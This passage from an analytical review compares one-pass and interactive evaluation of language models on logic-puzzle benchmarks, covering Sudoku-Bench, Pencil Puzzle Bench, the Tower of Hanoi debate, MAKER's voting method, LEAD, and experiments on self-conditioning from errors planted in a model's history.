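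These results are for the models of early 2025, and scores have risen a great deal since. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort led the benchmark in March 2026, with 80.0% on the 4×4 grids and 25.7% on the 9×9 grids. Projects of AI's *GPT-5 becomes first AI to solve full 9x9 puzzles* gives it 33% overall. That title's claim is doubtful, because o3-mini had already solved two 9×9 puzzles in the original results. Neither newsletter separates the two modes, so the newer scores do not show whether interaction has become more useful. They do suggest that the original comparison had little chance of finding a difference, because almost every model scored zero in both modes on 85 of the 100 puzzles. GPT-5 solved about 18 of the 9×9 puzzles, which would leave much more room for one mode to beat the other.

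### Pencil Puzzle Bench: checking and undoing

*Pencil Puzzle Bench*, by Justin Waugh, uses a wider range of logic puzzles that people solve on paper by shading cells, drawing loops or dividing a grid. It has 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties, including Sudoku. A solver program has confirmed that each puzzle has a single solution. Waugh tested 51 models in one pass and 48 of them interactively, because the other three could not call tools.

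In the one-pass mode, the model writes a list of moves, such as a left click on the cell in column 3, row 5. In the interactive mode, it can make one or more moves at a time, see the resulting board and ask for a check. The check reports any broken rule and the location of the error, for example two adjacent shaded cells in a puzzle that forbids them. The model can then change its earlier moves or clear the board and start again. If it stops too soon, the environment prompts it to continue. A run ends when the model solves the puzzle, gives up, reaches 5,000 moves or is cut off by a technical failure. The median run lasted 29 turns and 17 minutes, but one lasted 1,221 turns.

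The table compares three configurations on the puzzles each one attempted in both modes. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude's extended thinking serves a similar purpose, and users can turn it off.

| Configuration | Shared puzzles | Solved in one pass | Solved interactively | Cost per attempt, one-pass | Cost per attempt, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
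| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% | $3.76 | $9.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% | $3.18 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 30 | 0.0% | 30.0% | $0.05 | $10.89 |

The one-pass costs are averages over all 300 puzzles. On the 84 shared puzzles, the two strongest configurations rank differently in one pass than with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking solved 24 in one pass and GPT-5.2 solved 17, but with tools Claude solved 28 and GPT-5.2 solved 47. This reversal can't be predicted from their one-pass scores on the full set of 300, which were nearly equal at 27.3% and 27.0%.

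Without thinking, Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, each solved one of the 300 puzzles in one pass. Interactively, Opus 4.6 solved nine of 30 and Opus 4.5 solved one. The one-pass task was too hard for both models to reveal the large difference between them in interactive mode.

Waugh's conclusion that models with weak one-pass results benefit disproportionately from interaction is true of only some of them. A precise error message helps only a model that can work out what to change. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off solved one of 300 puzzles in one pass and none of 30 interactively. With the tools, 21 of the 48 models solved nothing, although two of those had technical failures in every run. GPT-4o never solved a puzzle interactively, at an average cost of $55.57 per attempt.

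### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Interaction helped much more in one benchmark than in the other. The error rule may explain this better than the updated board, which both benchmarks show the model. *Sudoku-Bench* compares each digit with the solution and ends the run at the first mismatch, even if the digit breaks no rule that the model could have checked. In one of Sakana AI's transcripts, a model put a 1 in an otherwise empty row of a 6×6 grid. Nothing on the board conflicted with it, but the solution had a 4 there, so the run ended after one digit.

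*Pencil Puzzle Bench* lets a model make a wrong move, follow its consequences until they break a rule, and then go back. The environment records the moves and detects contradictions. In the interactive mode of Sudoku-Bench, a model can search this way only in its reasoning before it commits to a digit, just as it does in one pass. This mode is therefore close to one-pass scoring split across several turns, with more chances to fail on format and no way to recover from a mistake.

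Pencil Puzzle Bench checks the board against the puzzle's rules, not its solution, so it doesn't flag a wrong move that is still legal. The contradiction may appear many moves later. To recover, the model must then find which of its earlier moves caused it, which takes more than following an error message.

Even so, the error rule is probably not the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were tested on both benchmarks, and neither gained from interaction in either. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of 300 puzzles in one pass and none of 30 with tools, and GPT-4.1 solved none either way. The large gains all came from later models, which may be better at using tools and long histories. The benchmarks also use different puzzles, and the interactive mode of Pencil Puzzle Bench allowed far more computation. Running one benchmark's puzzles under the other's error rule, with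 the same models, would help separate these explanations.

### Puzzle subsets and single runs

Pencil Puzzle Bench warns that its headline scores are not a paired comparison, because the one-pass and interactive scores cover different sets of puzzles. The one-pass scores cover all 300 puzzles, but 45 of the 48 models attempted only 30 of them interactively, from four varieties. The top three models also attempted a set of 60 interactively, covering all 20 varieties. After accounting for overlap between the two sets, these three models attempted 84 puzzles both ways.

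The choice of puzzles affects the measured gain from interaction. The 30-puzzle set has a median of 89 required moves, compared with 54 in the full benchmark, and Waugh chose its four varieties partly because they would "elicit meaningful agentic iteration". This may favor the interactive mode. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had a one-pass success rate of 27.0% on the full benchmark and 20.2% on the shared puzzles. Its gain is 29 percentage points when calculated from the headline scores, but 36 when both modes are compared on the same puzzles. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, the headline scores overstate the gain, giving 6.0 points instead of 4.8.

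Each configuration also had only one run per puzzle, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. GPT-5.2's gain is too large to be luck. Even in the least favorable case, if the two modes solved entirely different puzzles, chance would produce a split of 47 to 17 less than once in a thousand times. Opus 4.6 with thinking gained four puzzles of 84. Even in the most favorable case, if it lost none of its earlier solves, chance would produce a change that one-sided about one time in eight, so its gain may be due to chance.

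### Computation and technical failures

An interactive run usually gives the model more chances to reason. Based on the costs in the table, an interactive attempt by Opus 4.6 without thinking was about 200 times as expensive as a one-pass attempt. In its five-cent one-pass attempts, the model wrote down moves with hardly any working. The interactive mode let it think between moves, so its rise from zero to 30% may be due as much to the extra writing as to the error messages.

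One way to adjust for cost is to compare an interactive attempt with the number of one-pass attempts the same money would buy, using Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. An interactive attempt by GPT-5.2 at its highest effort cost as much as 2.6 one-pass attempts. If every one-pass attempt had a 20.2% chance of solving each puzzle, 2.6 attempts would solve about 44% of the puzzles, less than the 56.0% the model solved interactively. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, two one-pass attempts at 28.6% would solve 49%, well above the 33.3% it solved interactively.

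These estimates overstate one-pass performance, because puzzles vary in difficulty and a model that fails one once will often fail it again. But the recorded interactive costs are too low, since they omit the computation of runs that ended in a technical failure. If the true interactive cost for GPT-5.2 was 50% higher than recorded, the one-pass estimate would rise to 58%. GPT-5.2 therefore probably does better with interaction after accounting for cost, but this is not certain.

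Technical failures ended a large share of the runs, and the benchmark counts those runs as unsolved. For GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, 29 of 84 interactive runs failed this way (27.8% on the baseline puzzles and 39.6% on the additional ones). For one-pass scoring, the detailed results list 132 failures in 300 attempts (44%), although the paper's text gives a rate of 35%. All of the failed one-pass requests broke off after one to four hours, which suggests a server time limit.

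Such a limit could create a gap between the modes even if feedback didn't help, because a model working in one pass has to finish all its reasoning within one request. With tools, it can spread the reasoning over many requests, each of which may finish in time. GPT-5.2's results at the next lower effort setting suggest that the limit doesn't explain the whole gap. Only three of 300 one-pass requests and one of 30 interactive runs failed there, but the success rate was still higher with tools, at 36.7% against 20.7%, though on different sets of puzzles.

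The failures had the opposite effect for Claude. Opus 4.6 with thinking lost 11 of 300 one-pass attempts to them but 33 of 84 interactive runs, so its small gain may be an underestimate. If every broken run had succeeded, it would have solved 61 of the 84 puzzles, more than the 47 that GPT-5.2 is known to have solved. That is very unlikely, but it means that even the ranking of the two leaders depends partly on server failures.

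Leaving out the broken runs would not make the comparison fair, because they probably include many that were going badly. The environment prompts a model that stops to continue, so a stuck model can keep running until something breaks. With thinking turned off, Opus 4.6 had nine successes, one failure and 20 broken runs, which gives a 90% success rate if only completed runs are counted. Rerunning the broken runs under the same limits would be better than excluding them.

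### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same puzzles, model version, reasoning setting, time limit per request and definition of success in both modes. The instructions would also be the same, apart from the answer format. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, however, only the interactive prompt tells the model that the puzzle is solvable and that the number of moves counts toward its grade. Running each puzzle several times in each mode would show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance.

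Total computation should also be equal. A one-pass model could use its remaining budget for more attempts, with the same checker testing whether any of them succeeds. Equal budgets are not perfectly neutral, because an interactive model uses part of its budget to reread the history at each turn, but they are fairer than comparing a method that costs five cents with one that costs eleven dollars.

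Even a comparison that meets all these conditions shows only whether the interactive features help as a group. To find out which ones matter, a researcher would add them one at a time, starting with answering in stages, then the updated board, then the check, and finally permission to undo. The two benchmarks above differ in several of these features at once.

The harness, the software that connects the model to the environment, needs the same care. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness for a set of interactive puzzle games. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the run can continue. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.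 A model can therefore score low on an interactive test because the harness discards information from earlier turns. Sudoku-Bench discards all but the last five responses, though its short runs make this less of a concern.

### Later benchmarks

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to a well-matched comparison. It tests 12 models on the same 300 planning tasks, both in one pass and one step at a time with feedback. All 12 scored higher with the step-by-step method, by an average of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 45).

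The ranking changed much less than the scores. The rank correlation between the modes was 0.93, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The 12 models typically moved about one place. For the 11 models in Sudoku-Bench with complete scores in both modes, the correlation was 0.77, or 0.38 without the three that solved nothing. Some of this difference is noise, since a single puzzle can move a model several places in Sudoku-Bench. Interaction can therefore raise the average score a lot with little effect on the ranking, or change the ranking with almost no average gain.

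Other comparisons change the information available as well as the procedure. *Ego2World* (2026) uses simulated kitchens built from cooking videos, in which the model sees only its immediate surroundings. Over 92 goals, a model that replanned after each success or failure did substantially better than one that wrote its whole plan at the start, but the latter had to plan before seeing most of the kitchen. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) contains an extreme case, a set of riddles in which the model can ask questions about a strange story for up to 20 rounds. All the models scored 0% when they had to answer from the story alone. This confirms that the questions are necessary, but it does not measure one-pass reasoning, because the story does not contain enough information to find the answer.

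Newer models appear in benchmarks of both kinds, but on different puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) grades written answers to puzzles. On a set of 255, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The results also include the number of technical errors for each model. *Witness* (2026) tests models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on interactive puzzle games, using the same harness for every model and five runs per game. The computation is still unequal, since GPT-6 Astra reasoned at its maximum setting while Opus 5 had a budget of 16,000 tokens per call. Comparing a model's ranks in the two benchmarks would mix the effect of interaction with differences in the puzzles, the settings and the models included.

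## The Tower of Hanoi tests, in one pass and move by move

The benchmarks above change several features of the protocol at once, so we cannot tell from them which one matters. The Tower of Hanoi allows a closer comparison because several groups have tested it under different protocols, most of them in response to a one-pass test from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limits. Critics replied that the test's format had caused the failures.

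### Apple's one-pass test

Besides the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues used Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap ends of a row; River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat; and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the rules, the starting and goal positions, and a worked solution for three disks. The model wrote all its moves in one response, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played through the moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even one longer than necessary.

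Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They report 25 answers per model at each size, after filtering out answers in the wrong format.

With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and solved almost nothing beyond that. R1 solved 18.2% at eight disks and none at nine. That percentage cannot come from 25 answers, so the number of answers must have varied. Models without long reasoning failed at smaller sizes. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their token limits.

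The drop is too steep for a constant error rate per move to explain it. Under the p^n formula, a model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles would solve 81% with seven disks and 66% with eight.

Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where each failed answer first went wrong. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023. With eight disks, the paper puts it around move 40 in one passage and around move 50 in another. Some answers for 12 disks failed before move 50, although the same model got past move 100 with ten disks.

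These early failures are surprising because the first 31 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution also solve a five-disk puzzle, with the middle peg as the target. A model that typically fails at move 40 or 50 has an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, it would solve only about half of five-disk puzzles, but the models solve nearly all of them. The models therefore seem to make more errors per move on a larger puzzle, even in the moves it shares with a smaller one.

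In another condition, Shojaee and colleagues added the solution to the prompt as a recursive program in pseudocode. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They had expected an improvement, since following a procedure should take less work than finding one.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that does not require a collapse of reasoning. In their account, a model makes small errors in attention, the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant parts of the text so far. These errors add up over the length of a task, and the answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. Errors at different points are correlated, so accuracy does not follow p^n. Their formula has two fitted parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which a model can plausibly err. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is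 1 − exp(−1/(rc^2)).

If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and c is the number of moves, this version of the formula predicts that it will solve 16% of seven-disk puzzles and 4% of eight-disk ones. A gradual build-up of noise can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. Accumulated noise less clearly explains why a 12-disk answer would fail before move 50, when the list of moves is no longer than at the same point in a ten-disk answer.

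### Output limits, impossible puzzles and missing tools

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models failed because they reached their output limits, not because they lacked the ability to solve the puzzle. Lawsen claimed in the original abstract, still on the Hugging Face page *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, that the Tower of Hanoi experiments "systematically exceed" those limits at the puzzle sizes where models failed. The estimate behind this claim assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which models do not do.

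Lawsen later corrected the comment. At ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for 12. It first exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens at 13 disks, where it takes about 82,000. In the corrected comment, Lawsen accepts that most models fail well before they reach the limit.

Lawsen's revised explanation is that models choose to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies a related tendency, called "context anxiety", and uses a Tower of Hanoi prompt as one of its tests. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first failure comes far too early for the token limit to be the cause. This answers Lawsen's original claim better than the revised one, because a model that chooses to stop at move 50 also fails long before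 the end of the list.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure. The result shows that the models could produce the algorithm, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry out the solution's 32,767 moves themselves.

Lawsen found a clear mistake in the River Crossing test. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing for not finding one. They have since dropped those cases and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that most of their models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

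Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the models had no tools. They argue that the test measured how well a model can write out thousands of steps itself, when it would normally write a program to do so. Their own experiments used River Crossing, not the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. With a Python interpreter, it attempted a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It wrote a plan and simulated it, and when the plan failed, it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, with the same tool, ran a flawed plan without detecting the flaw.

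In effect, o4-mini built its own environment and used the feedback from it, so this test is closer to interactive evaluation than to one-pass scoring. But it is a case study and gives no success rate for the 20-pair puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues respond that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test, as allowing software would in an exam on integration by hand. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure unaided execution, but it makes their results a poor guide to what a model can do with ordinary software.

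Khan and colleagues also ask for a baseline that accounts for accumulated error. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the 13-disk puzzle 44% of the time. But it would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time, so an error rate that low cannot explain the failures Apple found.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the failures by setting R1's temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero. R1 then failed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness is not the main cause. The test does not rule out accumulated error, because a model can also make the same error every time.

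### A few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by having Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro solve puzzles of three to ten disks in stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt started from the position those moves had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently on puzzles of about eight disks or more. The number of tokens it used per request rose with the number of disks and then fell once the puzzle became too hard, much as in Apple's results.

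This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, because no response had to contain more than a few moves. It is weaker evidence that short turns do not help, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not report a one-pass Tower of Hanoi test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared its results with success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 that they had estimated by eye from Apple's graphs. They also ran only ten trials per size, and even if all ten fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

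In a second version, two models took turns proposing the next few moves. Neither received the current position, so each had to infer it from the other's latest moves and a shared memory. The results were clearly worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal. The experiment does not show whether the missing position or the division of work caused the decline, because the second version introduced both.

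On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Apple's results suggest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size used in Apple's three-pair puzzle. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, puzzles that have few valid solutions. The puzzle size at which the models in Apple's study failed is therefore not a limit for reasoning models in general.

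### A move tool and a visible board

Su and colleagues gave models more help through the move-by-move loop described at the start, and compared this with a one-pass baseline on puzzles of up to eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 both failed on smaller puzzles with the move tool than in one pass. Output length does not explain the one-pass failures, because no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

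In the interactive runs, failure was associated with looping, partly because of how the test handles errors. When the environment blocks illegal moves and every legal move is reversible, a run can fail only if the model gives up or keeps moving without solving the puzzle until the run ends. An error that would have made a one-pass answer illegal can therefore cause failure only in one of these two ways.

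Su and colleagues also found that, with eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated a sequence of moves it had already made from there about 40% of the time. A model that always chose the same move in the same position would loop forever after a single return. The record of earlier moves should have allowed the models to detect the repetition, but they often failed to use it.

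Su and colleagues then use Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each model's choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. It runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for choices that never overlap. As the number of disks increased, the models' play moved further from both. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning. The growing distance from perfect play does show that the choices got worse, but the distance from random play is less informative, because even a perfect player, who always picks the best of three legal moves, would score about 0.46 against the random player.

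Su and colleagues propose that a move-by-move format interrupts memorized solutions. This would explain why models did worse with the move tool, but they did not test it separately. They also ran each condition only once, so a small difference in the puzzle size at which a model failed could be due to chance. The reasoning models in the study, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, took only the one-pass test, so the results do not show whether a reasoning model would benefit from seeing the board after every move.

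### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues published their 20-disk solution in November 2025, a few months after these failures. Their system, MAKER, combined the step-by-step voting described earlier with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning.

The prompt for each move contains a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returns its next move and the resulting position, which becomes the input to the next call. No simulator corrects this position, so if the system accepted a wrong one, it would pass the error on to every later call.

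The strategy works for any even number of disks. A standard rule of this kind alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that does not involve that disk. A model that knows the position and the previous move can apply this rule without planning ahead. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether a model can carry out a method, without also testing whether it can find one.

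For short answers, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was about one in a thousand. At that rate, a chain of single calls would average about 1,000 moves before its first error and would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle. MAKER therefore required a lead of three votes for each move. If errors are independent, the voting formula given earlier predicts that a lead of two would complete the puzzle without an error about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time.

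Voting is practical here because each call covers only one move. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to reach a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, it grows only slightly faster than the number of moves in the solution.

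MAKER discards suspicious answers, a practice Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It removes answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that both kinds often appear when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Red-flagging mainly helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds to decide.

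MAKER is closer to a million short one-pass tests, each starting where the previous one ended, than to an interactive evaluation in the usual sense. It receives no feedback from an environment and works from positions it produced itself.

### Mistakes that voting cannot correct

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested whether isolated steps work as well on another puzzle. They supplied the solution strategy, did not allow tools, and had the models write each move and the resulting position. They compared isolated steps with writing the whole solution in a single response and with restarts, in which the model completed as many steps as it chose and then continued from its latest position in a new prompt. Isolated steps generally worked best, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

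On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step in puzzles of up to 12 disks. If errors are independent, voting on each step and accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, even at an 8% error rate.

The errors in Checkers Jumping, the same puzzle as Apple's Checker Jumping, were much less evenly spread. Most steps had almost no errors, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half of the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more likely. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten only 2%. Once the system has accepted the wrong position, later calls cannot detect the error because they aren't given the earlier steps. Pushkin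 and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

The difficult steps were caused by errors in copying out long rows of identical checkers, where o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini usually chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong position. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, most of o4-mini's errors were in choosing the move.

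This difference suggests that an environment that computed each new position would help more in Checkers Jumping, where it would probably remove most of the difficult steps, than in the Tower of Hanoi, where the model would still have to choose the move. This fits the results of Su and colleagues and of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, whose models failed even though they could see the current position.

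Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, looks ahead when a step seems difficult. The system first collects several independent answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight steps from the current position and eight from the previous position. The system discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. It then counts the remaining sequences' answers for the next step as votes, and continues until one answer leads by three.

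Looking ahead can help because a wrong position may lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which the model can notice and correct. It can also help because a step may be harder at the start of a response than in the middle of one.

On the puzzle with 12 checkers on each side, which takes 168 moves, o4-mini never succeeded with isolated steps alone. It succeeded in 16% of runs with voting and 56% with LEAD, which used more than four times as many tokens as voting. With 13 on each side, LEAD succeeded in 76% of runs. LEAD can still accept a mistake if all the initial answers agree on it. This was so common for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers on each side that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial answers to 70. LEAD can prevent errors, but it cannot undo a step after accepting it.

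### What each test supplied

The table compares the Tower of Hanoi tests by what the model received. Unless otherwise noted, the model had to choose its own strategy.

| Test | Strategy | Current position | History | Error feedback | Voting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, one pass | Recursive program, in one condition only | Start only | The model's own response | None | No | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
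| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a few moves per prompt | None | In each prompt | None | None | No | Consistent failure from about eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two models | None | Inferred by the models | Shared memory | None from an environment | No | Struggled from four disks, often looping |
| Su and colleagues, move tool | None | After every move | All earlier moves | Illegal moves blocked | No | Collapse at fewer disks than in one pass |
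| Meyerson and colleagues, isolated steps | Rule for the next move | The system's own accepted position | Previous move only | None | Lead of three | 20 disks without an error |
| Pushkin and Abbé, isolated steps | Supplied | The model's own position | None | None | Not in this measurement | At most 8% errors on any step, up to 12 disks |

Voting explains how MAKER could complete a million moves, but even without voting, isolated steps could succeed where other tests fail. With one error per thousand moves, a chain of single calls would solve eight disks about 77% of the time and ten disks about 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed consistently at about eight disks, even though it also received the current position and could answer in short stages. The most obvious remaining difference is that GPT-4.1 mini had a strategy. The number of moves per call also differed, so the comparison does not isolate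 the strategy's effect.

This explanation is consistent with Apple's finding that the recursive program did not help. To follow that program, a model has to remember which of many nested subproblems it is working on, whereas with MAKER's strategy it can determine the next move from the information in the prompt.

A strategy may therefore help only when the model can apply it without keeping track of much else. Repeating Su and colleagues' experiment with MAKER's strategy in the prompt could test this. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped looping, its main difficulty would be finding the right move. If it kept looping, the long record of moves or the format of the tool would be a more likely cause.

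A record of earlier moves may also matter. Both tests in which looping was common gave the models one, whereas the isolated steps gave them almost no history. Mistakes in the record could lead to more mistakes, an effect known as self-conditioning. But neither test varied the history alone, and both also left the model to find its own strategy.

### Claims about reasoning in general

Some researchers draw conclusions that go well beyond these tests. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely the reproduction of likely patterns. Khan and colleagues argue that the models can reason but lack the means to act. Meyerson and colleagues leave the question to philosophers.

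Several models available in 2025 could not reliably write out a solution of a few hundred moves. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time did not prevent failure, and neither did showing the board to two models without long reasoning. Yet a small model could choose and carry out a single move almost perfectly once it had a suitable strategy. Whether the models can reason depends partly on whether "reasoning" means finding a method, choosing each move or carrying out many moves without a mistake, and no result on this puzzle can settle which definition to use.

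The puzzle is also unusually well known. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models they tested got much further in the Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. If so, the puzzle size at which a model fails depends on its training data as well as its ability, which makes it harder to draw general conclusions from one puzzle.

No published study appears to have repeated the move-by-move Tower of Hanoi test on models released in 2026. LEAD includes GPT-5.2, but it gives the model the strategy, and its main results are for Checkers Jumping. Newer models could well produce different results, since GPT-5.2 gained a great deal from interaction in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, where the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gained nothing.

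A new test could give reasoning models the same puzzles in one pass and with a move tool, with many runs at each size. It could also start from random legal positions instead of a full stack, since models are much less likely to have memorized those solutions. If their advantage in one pass then disappeared, Su and colleagues' explanation would become more plausible.

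## Experiments that change the state and history the model sees

The Tower of Hanoi tests did not show why models went wrong even when they could see the board. The models may have planned badly, or the record of their own earlier moves may have misled them. To find out which, researchers have to change what the model sees while keeping the task the same. Several groups have done this with simpler tasks by withholding or supplying the current state, shortening the history, or inserting errors into it.

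### A running sum that nobody corrects

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves the model only execution by supplying both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is in the prompt, in a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. The plan is the sequence of words, which the model receives one per turn. The model looks up each word's value, adds it to the total so far and answers with the new total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the right answers are 88, 57 and −7.

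No program shows the model the correct total. Its only record of the state is its own last answer, which stays in the conversation whether it is right or wrong. The next word also doesn't depend on the model's answer. The task therefore has many turns but lacks the externally updated state that most interactive evaluations provide.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The horizon formula gives the same result for a model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, but the real models started higher and got worse as the run went on. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

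Models were close to perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly but had to keep the running total, accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that managing the state is the main source of error. This is surprising because the model can read its previous total in the conversation. The main difference from adding two given numbers is that one number is now the model's own last answer, at the end of a growing list of similar answers.

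### Planting errors in the history

The decline could occur because the conversation grows longer or because it contains errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers were wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy drops further as the share of errors rises, the errors must cause the further drop, because the length has not changed.

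Sinha and colleagues found that when the history contained no errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same origin as a model's useful ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of wrong answers, and larger models are better at picking up patterns.

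The grading counts only each change to the total, so a model that replaced a wrong total with the correct one would lose the point. Some of these errors may therefore have been corrections. Corrections are unlikely to explain many of the errors by models that answer directly, since even the large ones could not reliably add more than about six values in one turn without written reasoning.

Tests on other tasks also suggest that mistakes do harm beyond making the context longer. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a study of small models that write code, found that including a model's own failed program in the prompt lowered its success rate by 6.1 percentage points. Including two solved examples from other problems, which added a comparable amount of code, did not lower it. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of mistakes, because the solved examples were both correct and from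 different problems.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) used randomly chosen wrong options as the planted mistakes in multiple-choice questions. Models often repeated these mistakes, and became more susceptible as the number of planted mistakes grew. A mistake can therefore mislead a model that was unlikely to make it on its own. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar build-up in small agents, which repeated tool calls they had just seen fail. A second failure of the same call strengthened the tendency to repeat it by 3.33 nats (a logarithmic unit), or a factor of about 28, which could easily turn one bad move into a loop.

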